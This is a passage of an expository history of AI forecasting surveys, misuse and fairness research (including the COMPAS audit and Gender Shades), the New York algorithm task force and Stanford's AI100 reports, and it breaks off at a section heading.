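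The wording of the questions strongly affected the forecasts. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their average estimate of the probability reached 50 per cent only after 122 years, 77 years later than the estimate for tasks. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, also produced later dates, but the effect was smaller. Grace and colleagues did not know which of these two versions was more accurate, so they averaged them. The gap between the answers for tasks and occupations shows that the forecasts were not settled beliefs, and it would be unwise to plan around the exact date.

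For several years the main forecast hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, put the 50 per cent date at 2060, and a repeat of the original survey in 2022 gave the same year. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers, surveyed in autumn 2023, put it at 2047. The date for all occupations fell from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The two dates were still about 70 years apart.

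Some of the predictions about particular tasks can now be checked. In 2016 respondents expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 respondents underestimated the time needed for physical work, expecting a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within six years. In 2023 researchers still placed this in the future.

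More recent panels have also been too cautious about software. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected AI to solve 33 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. Anyone who took 2061 as a reason to wait would have been relying on people who badly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming.

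Katja Grace, who has led the series from the start, replied to critics in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the forecasting group she works with. Critics suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to answer. But in 2023 the respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5 per cent. Critics also suspected that the organisers wanted to please their funders, who for the first survey included FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Grace answered that money for such work was easy to find, and that the organisers spent much of it on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

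The more basic complaint is that nobody has a sound method for forecasting AI, so even a thousand researchers' answers are only guesses. Grace largely accepted this, but argued that governments already guess about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and might as well know what researchers think. The surveys also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, which they could do even if their forecasts were inaccurate.

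### A workshop: how people might misuse AI

On 19 and 20 February 2017, FHI and the two Cambridge centres held a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, the participants split into groups to imagine attacks and then defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. The chairs, Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of the Cambridge existential-risk centre, then wrote a draft with colleagues and sent it to all the participants and to other specialists. A year later the draft became *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which has 26 authors.

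*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would change security threats in three ways. It would make known attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. It would make new attacks possible, including attacks on the AI systems that defenders use. It would also make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

Spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker studies one victim and writes a message to suit, is a good example of the first change. It works better than sending everybody the same message, but it takes time, so criminals have had to choose between quality and quantity. Software that does the research and writing lets them send tailored messages to many people.

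*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers threats to digital, physical and political security. The physical threats include attacks using drones and attacks on machines such as self-driving cars. The political threats include mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The report describes these political threats as most worrying in authoritarian states, but says they might also make it harder for democracies to hold truthful public debates.

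Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work has harmful as well as beneficial uses, let this influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, above all computer security.
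- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

The paper's boldest idea for further study was that researchers might sometimes have to publish less. Machine learning was an unusually open field, and researchers routinely released their code. The paper suggested assessing the risks of some work before publication, or letting customers use a system through a central service without giving them the system itself. AI companies now sell access to most of their strongest models through such services, although they would probably have done so anyway for commercial reasons.

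Scenarios are weaker evidence than a survey or an experiment. They show that an attack is conceivable, and perhaps how someone would do it, but not how likely it is. Brundage and colleagues admitted that many of the cyber attacks they discussed were hypothetical and that they disagreed among themselves about a good deal. They dealt with this partly by considering only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They also recommended red teaming, in which an organisation has its own experts attack its systems, to find out how much skill the imagined attacks would take. Their narrow scope excluded dangers that involve no malicious intent, such as companies neglecting safety to beat one another to market.

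The author list partly supports the common complaint that everyone in this field knows everyone else. Eleven of the 26 worked at FHI or the Cambridge centres, one at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field, and three at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, lead author of the cleaning-robot paper. A group this close can easily mistake its own agreement for evidence. Still, the other eleven came from places such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the Center for a New American Security and the security company Endgame, and the fourth recommendation amounts to an admission that the circle was too small. Sandberg partly blamed the narrowness at FHI on Oxford, where it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic career.

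### What became of the centres

The two Cambridge centres have been part of the larger Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. The Berkeley centre kept to technical research. MIRI changed course most sharply, putting policy and public communication ahead of research in 2024 because it had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

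The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, it had met growing "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. As a result, much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million stayed unspent. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported Bostrom's complaint of a "pressure to conform" in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The headline indicates how harsh some of the institute's critics were.

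The university has given no comparable account. *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the university's statement, which called the decision "difficult", thanked the researchers for an important contribution and gave no reason. The detailed story therefore comes almost entirely from the institute. Sandberg did concede that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty, had several times made "serious missteps" in dealing with other parts of the university, and had kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had already left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and carried on as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

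## Institutes for the social effects of AI in use

A second group of institutes, most of them in New York and Massachusetts, studied software that officials and companies were already using to help decide who got bail, a job or a school place. The existential-risk centres, by contrast, mostly worried about machines that nobody had built yet. The institutes' researchers came from law, sociology and media studies as well as computer science, and some thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from harm that was already happening.

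### Fieldwork, workshops and yearly reports

Data & Society, which the researcher danah boyd founded in New York in 2014, did much of its work among people who use a system or work under it. Alex Rosenblat, for example, interviewed Uber drivers and read their online forums to learn how the company's app managed them, which she could not have learned from the code alone.

In 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop for computer scientists on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, alongside one of the field's large conferences. More workshops followed, and in February 2018 the subject got its own conference, held at New York University.

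AI Now began as a symposium in July 2016, one of a series of White House workshops on AI. Its organisers, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google, turned it into an institute at New York University the following year. It held symposia and published a yearly report with recommendations. The first recommendation in 2017 was that core public agencies should stop using "black box" systems that nobody had audited. The founders' jobs and some early funding from technology companies gave the institute inside knowledge of the industry, but also gave sceptics a reason to doubt its independence.

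The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, based at Harvard and MIT, paid for research instead of doing it.

### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

The field's best-known evidence came from audits. An auditor usually cannot see a system's code, but can feed it known inputs or collect its past results, then compare its error rates for different groups of people. Journalists carried out the most famous audit of the period.

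COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (now equivant), estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The defendant answers a questionnaire soon after arrest, and the software produces a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.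 They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, not counting traffic tickets and missed court dates. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" and compared the scores with who had reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
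| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with a higher score, was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was higher for white defendants.

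Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a higher score meant about the same thing for both races, as the last row of the table shows. It accused ProPublica of ignoring the higher base rate of reoffending among black defendants in the data, and of inflating the errors by counting medium scores as higher risk.

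ProPublica replied that the gap grew when it counted only high scores. By that measure, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be in the top category. It had also found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record. It acknowledged one error, which affected four of 10,985 people.

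Both sides had missed a bigger mistake in ProPublica's data. The criminal records ended in March 2016, so ProPublica could follow people for two years only if they were scored by about 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters had correctly dropped everyone scored later who had not reoffended, but had kept 998 people who had. Removing them lowers the share who reoffended from 51 to 43 per cent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. But the share of higher scorers who reoffended falls to 55 per cent for black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and makes COMPAS look worse, since roughly half of the people it marked as higher risk were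 not arrested again within two years.

### Why both sides could be right

Within months, several researchers had worked out that Northpointe and ProPublica were using two definitions of fairness that a tool can rarely meet together. The simplest proof is in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Four numbers describe how a tool that rates people as low or high risk performs in a given group:

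- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

Any three of them fix the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A hypothetical tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend and the tool correctly rates 70 per cent of them, or 1,050, as high risk. These are 60 per cent of everyone it rates high risk, so it gives that rating to 1,750 people, 700 of them wrongly. Since 1,500 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is about 0.47. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 600 people reoffend and the tool correctly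 rates 420 of them as high risk. It gives that rating to 700 people in total, 280 of them wrongly. Since 2,400 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is only about 0.12.

The tool treats a high rating the same way in both groups, but harmless people in the first group are four times as likely to get one as those in the second. Better programming cannot remove this difference while the other three numbers stay the same.

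Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that estimate each person's probability of reoffending. They set three conditions. The probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent chance do reoffend. The average score for reoffenders should be the same in every group, and so should the average score for non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those cases is close to true. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

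The theorem shows that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides, given different base rates and imperfect predictions. Northpointe's measure matters most to a judge interpreting a score, while ProPublica's matters most to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know the chance of being locked up anyway. Kleinberg and his co-authors deliberately did not choose between the two measures.

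Any choice has a drawback. Suppose a court wanted black defendants to have the same false positive rate as white ones, and a high rating to mean the same for both. Chouldechova calculated that the tool would then have to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's data. She thought it better, in at least some cases, to let the meaning of a high rating differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. But Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that when a score's meaning differs by group, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

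Keeping the difference in false positives also has a drawback. If a higher score added ten months to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would never reoffend, black defendants would serve on average about two months more than white defendants.

The theorem also takes the base rates as given, which is its weakest point as a defence of COMPAS, because the data record arrests and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch black offenders than white ones, policing causes part of the apparently unavoidable gap. She also found that black defendants who did not reoffend had 1.72 times the odds of a higher score, even after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. The base rates alone therefore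 do not make the tool fair. However, the gap does not prove that judges would do better without the tool, since she noted a large body of research in which statistical tools were usually more accurate than professional judgement.

Secrecy made all this harder to resolve. Outsiders and the company disagreed even about what went into the score. When a 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the great majority of these describe a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

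### "Gender Shades"

In *Gender Shades*, presented at the first fairness conference, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that guess from a photograph of a face whether it shows a man or a woman. Unlike the COMPAS reporters, they could test the products directly. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

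The existing collections of test photographs were a poor guide to how such software treats people with dark skin, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one standard set and 86.2 per cent of another. A program that was wrong about 1 per cent of lighter faces and 25 per cent of darker ones would still have an overall error rate of just over 4 per cent on the second set. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore put together a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by a dermatological scale of skin type and reported errors separately for each combination of skin type and sex.

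The products' error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Testing by sex or skin type alone would have hidden how poorly the software performed on darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within months, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified 31 per cent of them. This comparison is good evidence that being named in the audit, and not just general progress in the technology, prompted the improvement, but weaker evidence that companies will fix products that no outsider has tested.

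The argument continued after accuracy improved, because a face-recognition system that works equally well on everybody is also a better tool for surveillance. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon halted or ruled out sales to US police for the time being. The protests probably influenced the timing more than the study did, but the figures campaigners quoted came from the study.

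### A recommendation: the algorithmic impact assessment

Both audits came after the systems were in use. AI Now wanted public agencies to look for such problems before buying a system. Its proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), borrowed from American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project before approving it.

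An agency would first publish its own definition of an "automated decision system". It would then describe each system it had or wanted, including its purpose, the people affected and the timetable, and assess it for inaccuracy, bias and other harm. It would explain how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public could comment on all this and challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. The agency would have to renew the assessment periodically.

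AI Now's proposed assessments differed from the data protection assessments required by European law mainly in involving the public. The European assessments cover companies as well as governments, but organisations need not publish them and outside researchers have no built-in role. AI Now's would also cover systems that an agency acquired outside its usual purchasing process. New Orleans, for example, got a policing system free from the data company Palantir, so the city council had less chance to notice it.

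Reisman and colleagues did not expect assessments to solve everything, conceding that environmental assessments had not ended environmental damage, though officials had become more aware of it. They also listed trade secrecy and the cost of outside research as obstacles. Another weakness is that the agency assesses itself, and an agency that wants a system has a motive to find it harmless. The proposal relies on researchers and the public to correct this, which they can do only if they know which systems exist.

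### New York's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people cheat the systems. A later draft replaced this requirement with a public list of systems, a plan for releasing technical information about them (or reasons for withholding it), and a task force to make recommendations. The final version kept only the task force. The council passed it 47 to 0, and it became law in January 2018.

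The AI Now Institute (2018) urged the future task force to consider impact assessments. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members in May. They included Whittaker of AI Now and Barocas, who had helped start the fairness workshops, along with officials from the police and other agencies.

The outside members soon became frustrated. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a history published by AI Now, describes months of argument over what counts as an automated decision system. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost a year after the appointments, the chairs admitted that the task force still had not agreed on a definition or examined any of the city's systems, and that the city did not plan to give it a list of them. Outside members had repeatedly asked for this information. AI Now then compiled its own list from press reports and public documents.

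Members of the public had little chance to help. The first open forum took place that same month, and the organisers cut its public session short by half an hour. A later meeting in Queens was advertised only at the library that hosted it and on a councillor's Twitter account.

Richardson's account is not neutral, since AI Now had a member on the task force and had campaigned for disclosure throughout, but the official report supports much of it. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) acknowledged that it had not reached consensus on every issue, and that it was not always clear what counted as a "decision". The law covered any computerised algorithm that helped to make one, which could include an ordinary spreadsheet. Such a broad definition would create too much paperwork for agencies, but a narrow one would let them leave out whatever they preferred not to discuss.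 The task force also recorded briefings from a dozen city bodies, including the police, so its members had some information to work with. But the briefings it describes in detail were about matters such as procurement and privacy rules.

The task force collected more than 400 proposals and reduced them to eight recommendations, including a central office to guide agencies, more public education, and procedures for sharing information and assessing systems. None was binding, and the law did not require agencies to disclose anything that was proprietary or might interfere with police work. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer on the day the report came out. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reported that some former members, who had worked unpaid for 18 months, wished they had achieved more. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New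 York City looks to next steps*, the city had to defend itself against one member's public criticism.

The most basic request was eventually met. A week after the report, another councillor, Peter Koo, introduced a bill requiring annual reporting on the systems in use, and a version of it became law in 2022. Impact assessments made more progress in Canada, whose federal government required agencies to complete one by 2021, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. The Canadian version is a checklist, which is easier to enforce than AI Now's design but gives the public a smaller role.

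### AI Now and the conference in 2026

The fairness conference now belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, and still meets every year as FAccT. The AI Now Institute has moved further into politics. In December 2025 it brought local organisers together to discuss how to stop the expansion of data centres, and in June 2026 it testified to committees of both houses of Congress. It has also continued its work on New York, where in October 2026 it testified before the City Council and co-hosted an assembly at which Mayor Zohran Mamdani urged public officials to hold AI companies accountable.

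## Stanford's expert panels and their forecasts

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University asks a new panel of experts about every five years to assess the whole field and its effects on society. The institutes in New York and Massachusetts, by contrast, mostly examined one system at a time. AI100's first report, published in September 2016, includes several forecasts for 2030 that are specific enough to check.

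### How the study works

Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel of 2008–09, took the idea for AI100 to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June. He and Mary Horvitz funded the study with an endowment, which he said in a December 2016 talk would last as long as Stanford exists. Unlike most bodies of the period, AI100 therefore does not have to find a new funder every few years.

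A standing committee with rotating members runs the study. It frames the questions, recruits a separate study panel for each report and helps share the findings with people who might use them. Each panel was meant to work for about a year. According to AI100, the committee draws its members from sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, now chairs it.

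In a founding memo, Horvitz listed eighteen topics for the panels, from privacy and warfare to whether machines could be conscious. They included how well people had predicted advances in AI and whether people might lose control of superintelligent machines. Horvitz thought the study should address this last fear even if it was unwarranted, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by advising how to make them less likely. He also expected delays in deploying useful AI, for example in hospitals, to go on doing more harm than the dangers some people feared. The first panel largely shared this outlook.

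### Writing the first report

The committee had expected to spend several years planning, but within months AI was attracting so much public interest that the committee shortened the schedule. In the summer of 2015 it wrote the panel's instructions and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, as chair. The seventeen members began work that autumn. Most were AI researchers at universities or companies, but the panel also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo.

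The committee considered surveying the field's branches or examining a single technology closely. It chose instead to focus on life in a typical North American city in 2030, because many kinds of AI would come together there and affect one another. The panel had no time to cover the variety of cities elsewhere. The focus on city life also put military uses outside its scope.

According to Grosz and Stone, the panel's members first chose their topics in a series of online sessions. In February 2016 they met at the AAAI conference and drafted the sections in one day. They revised the drafts over the following months and met again in July to pick out the main messages. They deliberately gave little weight to opinions they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. This kept the report sober, but it also led the panel to rule out some futures as extreme without examining them closely.

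### What the panel found and advised

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers eight areas: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, work, and entertainment. For each, the panel looked back about 15 years and forward about 15.

The panel was most confident about transport, where progress had been quick. DARPA, a US military research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, and no team finished. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles. The panel expected such cars to drive better than people, and city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work. It could not tell whether total traffic would fall, because people shared cars, or rise, because cars made empty trips and people were willing to travel further. It was also unsure about cars that drive themselves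 but need a person ready to take over, because people become less attentive as these cars work better.

Household robots had developed much more slowly. About sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners were in use, but companies had found few other robots that people would buy. The panel mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of building reliable hardware, and expected home robots to remain limited to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. It expected AI in hospitals and schools to work alongside doctors and teachers.

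The section on poor communities has some of the most practical examples. Public agencies could use predictions to find children at risk of lead poisoning before they were exposed, whereas a blood test detects lead only after exposure. Software might also help choose which of the more than 5,000 homeless young people in Los Angeles should pass on advice about HIV to the others, who distrusted officials.

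The panel warned that predictive policing tools could single out innocent people or repeat old biases. But it thought AI might reduce discrimination overall, because a program is easier to audit than a person. The dispute over COMPAS, which had begun a few months earlier, shows that this is true only if the auditor can get the data.

The panel's three recommendations partly dealt with this problem:

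- Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. Without it, officials might block a useful system or simply take a company's word that a dangerous one was safe.
- Governments should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The panel pointed to US laws on computer fraud and copyright, which left it unclear whether academics and journalists could legally take apart a company's system to test it.
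- Public and private funders should spend more on studies of AI's social effects that combine several disciplines.

The panel advised against regulating AI as a whole, because nobody had a clear definition of AI and the risks of a surgical robot have little in common with those of a trading program. It wanted each industry to have its own rules, and it preferred broad duties, transparency and real enforcement to detailed instructions. Its evidence was a study of privacy law in five countries. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. In Germany and the United States, where the goals were vaguer but enforcement was meaningful, companies hired privacy specialists and took more responsibility themselves. The comparison is useful but small, and Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the study, sat on AI100's standing committee.

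### What critics objected to

Some readers complained that the panel's members came from too few fields and places. Grosz and Stone agreed, and blamed the short schedule. Fourteen of the seventeen members worked in the United States, and the other three in Canada, Israel and India. No member came from the institutes that studied existential risk.

That absence mattered because the panel took a firm position on the subject. It found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible".

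MIT Technology Review asked other researchers for their reactions, in an article reprinted in gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, found the report a refreshing change from the "experts of doom". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute agreed with it about the opportunities, but called the claim about superhuman robots controversial and said some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic about what machines could achieve. Stuart Russell accepted that there was no imminent threat, but objected that the panel's dismissal of people worried about long-term risk implied there was none.

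Russell was right that the second conclusion does not follow from the first. The panel's claim about robots is also hard to reconcile with its account of intelligence. The panel described intelligence as a spectrum on which a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If so, it is hard to see why progress should stop at the human level, and the panel gave no reason.

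One of its members, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a one-question survey, which AAAI sent in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are among the field's most distinguished researchers. It asked when people would achieve superintelligence as Nick Bostrom defined it, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 67 per cent of respondents expected it, but in more than 25 years. Etzioni saw this as a reason for calm, but it is also evidence against his own panel, since most of these experts thought that machines far more intelligent than people were possible.

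The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In a response printed below their article, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still insisted that scientists should judge the risk from data. That is reasonable where data exist, but nobody has data on a technology that hasn't been built, so confident reassurance is as hard to justify as confident alarm.

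### The 2016 forecasts, ten years on

The panel's forecasts run to 2030, so some of them still have about four years left.

| Forecast or judgement in 2016 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-driving transport will "soon be commonplace" | Wrong about "soon", undecided for 2030 |
| Each application needs years of dedicated research | Wrong for most work on a computer |
| No general-purpose AI exists, and growth will come from specialised systems | Right about 2016, wrong about what followed |
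| Superhuman robots are probably impossible | Undecided |
| AI will replace tasks before it replaces jobs | Undecided, but right so far |
| People will keep complex reasoning and creative work, which machines do less well | Wrong |
| Older methods will return as deep learning reaches its limits | Mostly wrong so far |

The panel cited a forecast that self-driving cars would be widely used by 2020, but they were not. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, but most people in a typical North American city still drive themselves. The panel had seen how fast the technology improved between 2004 and 2012 and expected progress to continue at a similar speed. Making the cars handle rare events safely, and proving to regulators in each city that they could, took much longer than expected.

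The panel underestimated how general AI systems would become. In 2016, a team that wanted software to translate contracts and a team that wanted software to write programs would each have collected its own data and built its own system. Today both can give written instructions to the same model. Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction in December 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. They warned readers not to assume that a machine able to drive a car could also fold laundry, because people wrongly generalise from one intelligent skill to another. This was good advice about the systems of the time, and it still partly applies to robots. But a single language model can now draft a letter, explain a proof and correct a program without having been built specially for any of these tasks.

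Such models also outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). A superhuman robot would also have to move and use its hands better than people do, so the panel's claim remains open, but the evidence since 2016 makes it less plausible.

The forecast about jobs is hard to test. If software takes over half the tasks of ten people who do the same work, their employer may need only five of them. AI would then have removed five jobs without eliminating the occupation. Neither falling employment nor the survival of every occupation would therefore show by itself whether the panel was right. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reported from AI100's latest assessment that AI's economic effect does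 not yet show up in national statistics. This fits the panel's expectation of gradual change. The panel also admitted that new jobs are harder to imagine than the loss of old ones, so a forecaster can easily miscount in either direction.

Its view of what work would remain for people has aged worst. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the latest panel found that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. Many people still earn a living in these fields, but no longer because machines cannot do the work.

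The panel's forecasts about entertainment were more accurate. It expected people to talk to machines in increasingly natural dialogue, and new tools to make it much easier for amateurs to compose music or produce films. Both happened well before 2030. The panel gave less thought to how such tools would affect evidence. The 2026 panel concluded that AI-made images, audio and video had ended the assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy.

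### The reports of 2021 and 2026

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the second panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. The panel replaced the first report's eight areas of city life with a list of standing questions that later panels would answer again, making the reports easier to compare. It also paid more attention than the first panel to harms, including disinformation, discrimination in medicine and the habit of treating AI as a cure for every social problem.

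In their introduction, reprinted by The Science of Where Magazine, the second panel's members presented their "insider's" perspective and the plan to repeat the study for at least a century as AI100's two unique strengths. Insiders know best what current systems can do, but the record of the 2016 forecasts suggests that they are less reliable at predicting what comes next.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired a panel of twelve, including Peter Norvig, co-author with Russell of a standard AI textbook. They answered twelve standing questions and added two longer studies. Several of their conclusions differ sharply from those of 2016. They found that military AI, which the first panel had left out, had become a transformative force in active wars, and that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were emerging.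 A few American and Chinese organisations dominated the most advanced work, and the public had had little say in it. The panel judged that AI was "not yet paying its way", although investment had outgrown earlier booms and the chip-maker Nvidia alone had accounted for more than 15 per cent of US stock market gains in 2025.

Wooldridge also revisited the second panel's predictions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), he asked in a talk on the report why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far "scaling the transformer" would go. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and scaling means training it with more data and computing power. The 2016 report points to one likely reason. The 2016 panel knew how much careful work each existing system had required and assumed the next would require as much. It also expected researchers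 to recognise the "inevitable limitations" of deep learning on its own and return to some older techniques. Instead, researchers found that making one kind of network much larger gave it many abilities they had previously tried to build separately.

The third panel has made a similar kind of prediction. It concluded that scaling is running into limits, because new high-quality data is running short and the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects future progress to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason about each question.

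The panel was more cautious about the overall pace of change. It expected that if that pace continued, the next five years would be as surprising as the last five, and it warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

In 2017 AI100 also started the AI Index, which publishes yearly data on research output, test results, investment and other measures. Yoav Shoham, a member of AI100's first standing committee, helped lead it with Brynjolfsson and others. The index is now an independent project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which also administers AI100. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition and has separate chapters on science, medicine and public opinion.

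## Government and parliamentary reports of 2016 to 2018

The first Stanford panel advised governments to acquire expertise in AI. Officials in Washington and members of Parliament in London were already collecting evidence by then, and both groups published reports on 12 October 2016. A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, published a longer report in April 2018.

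### From evidence to recommendations

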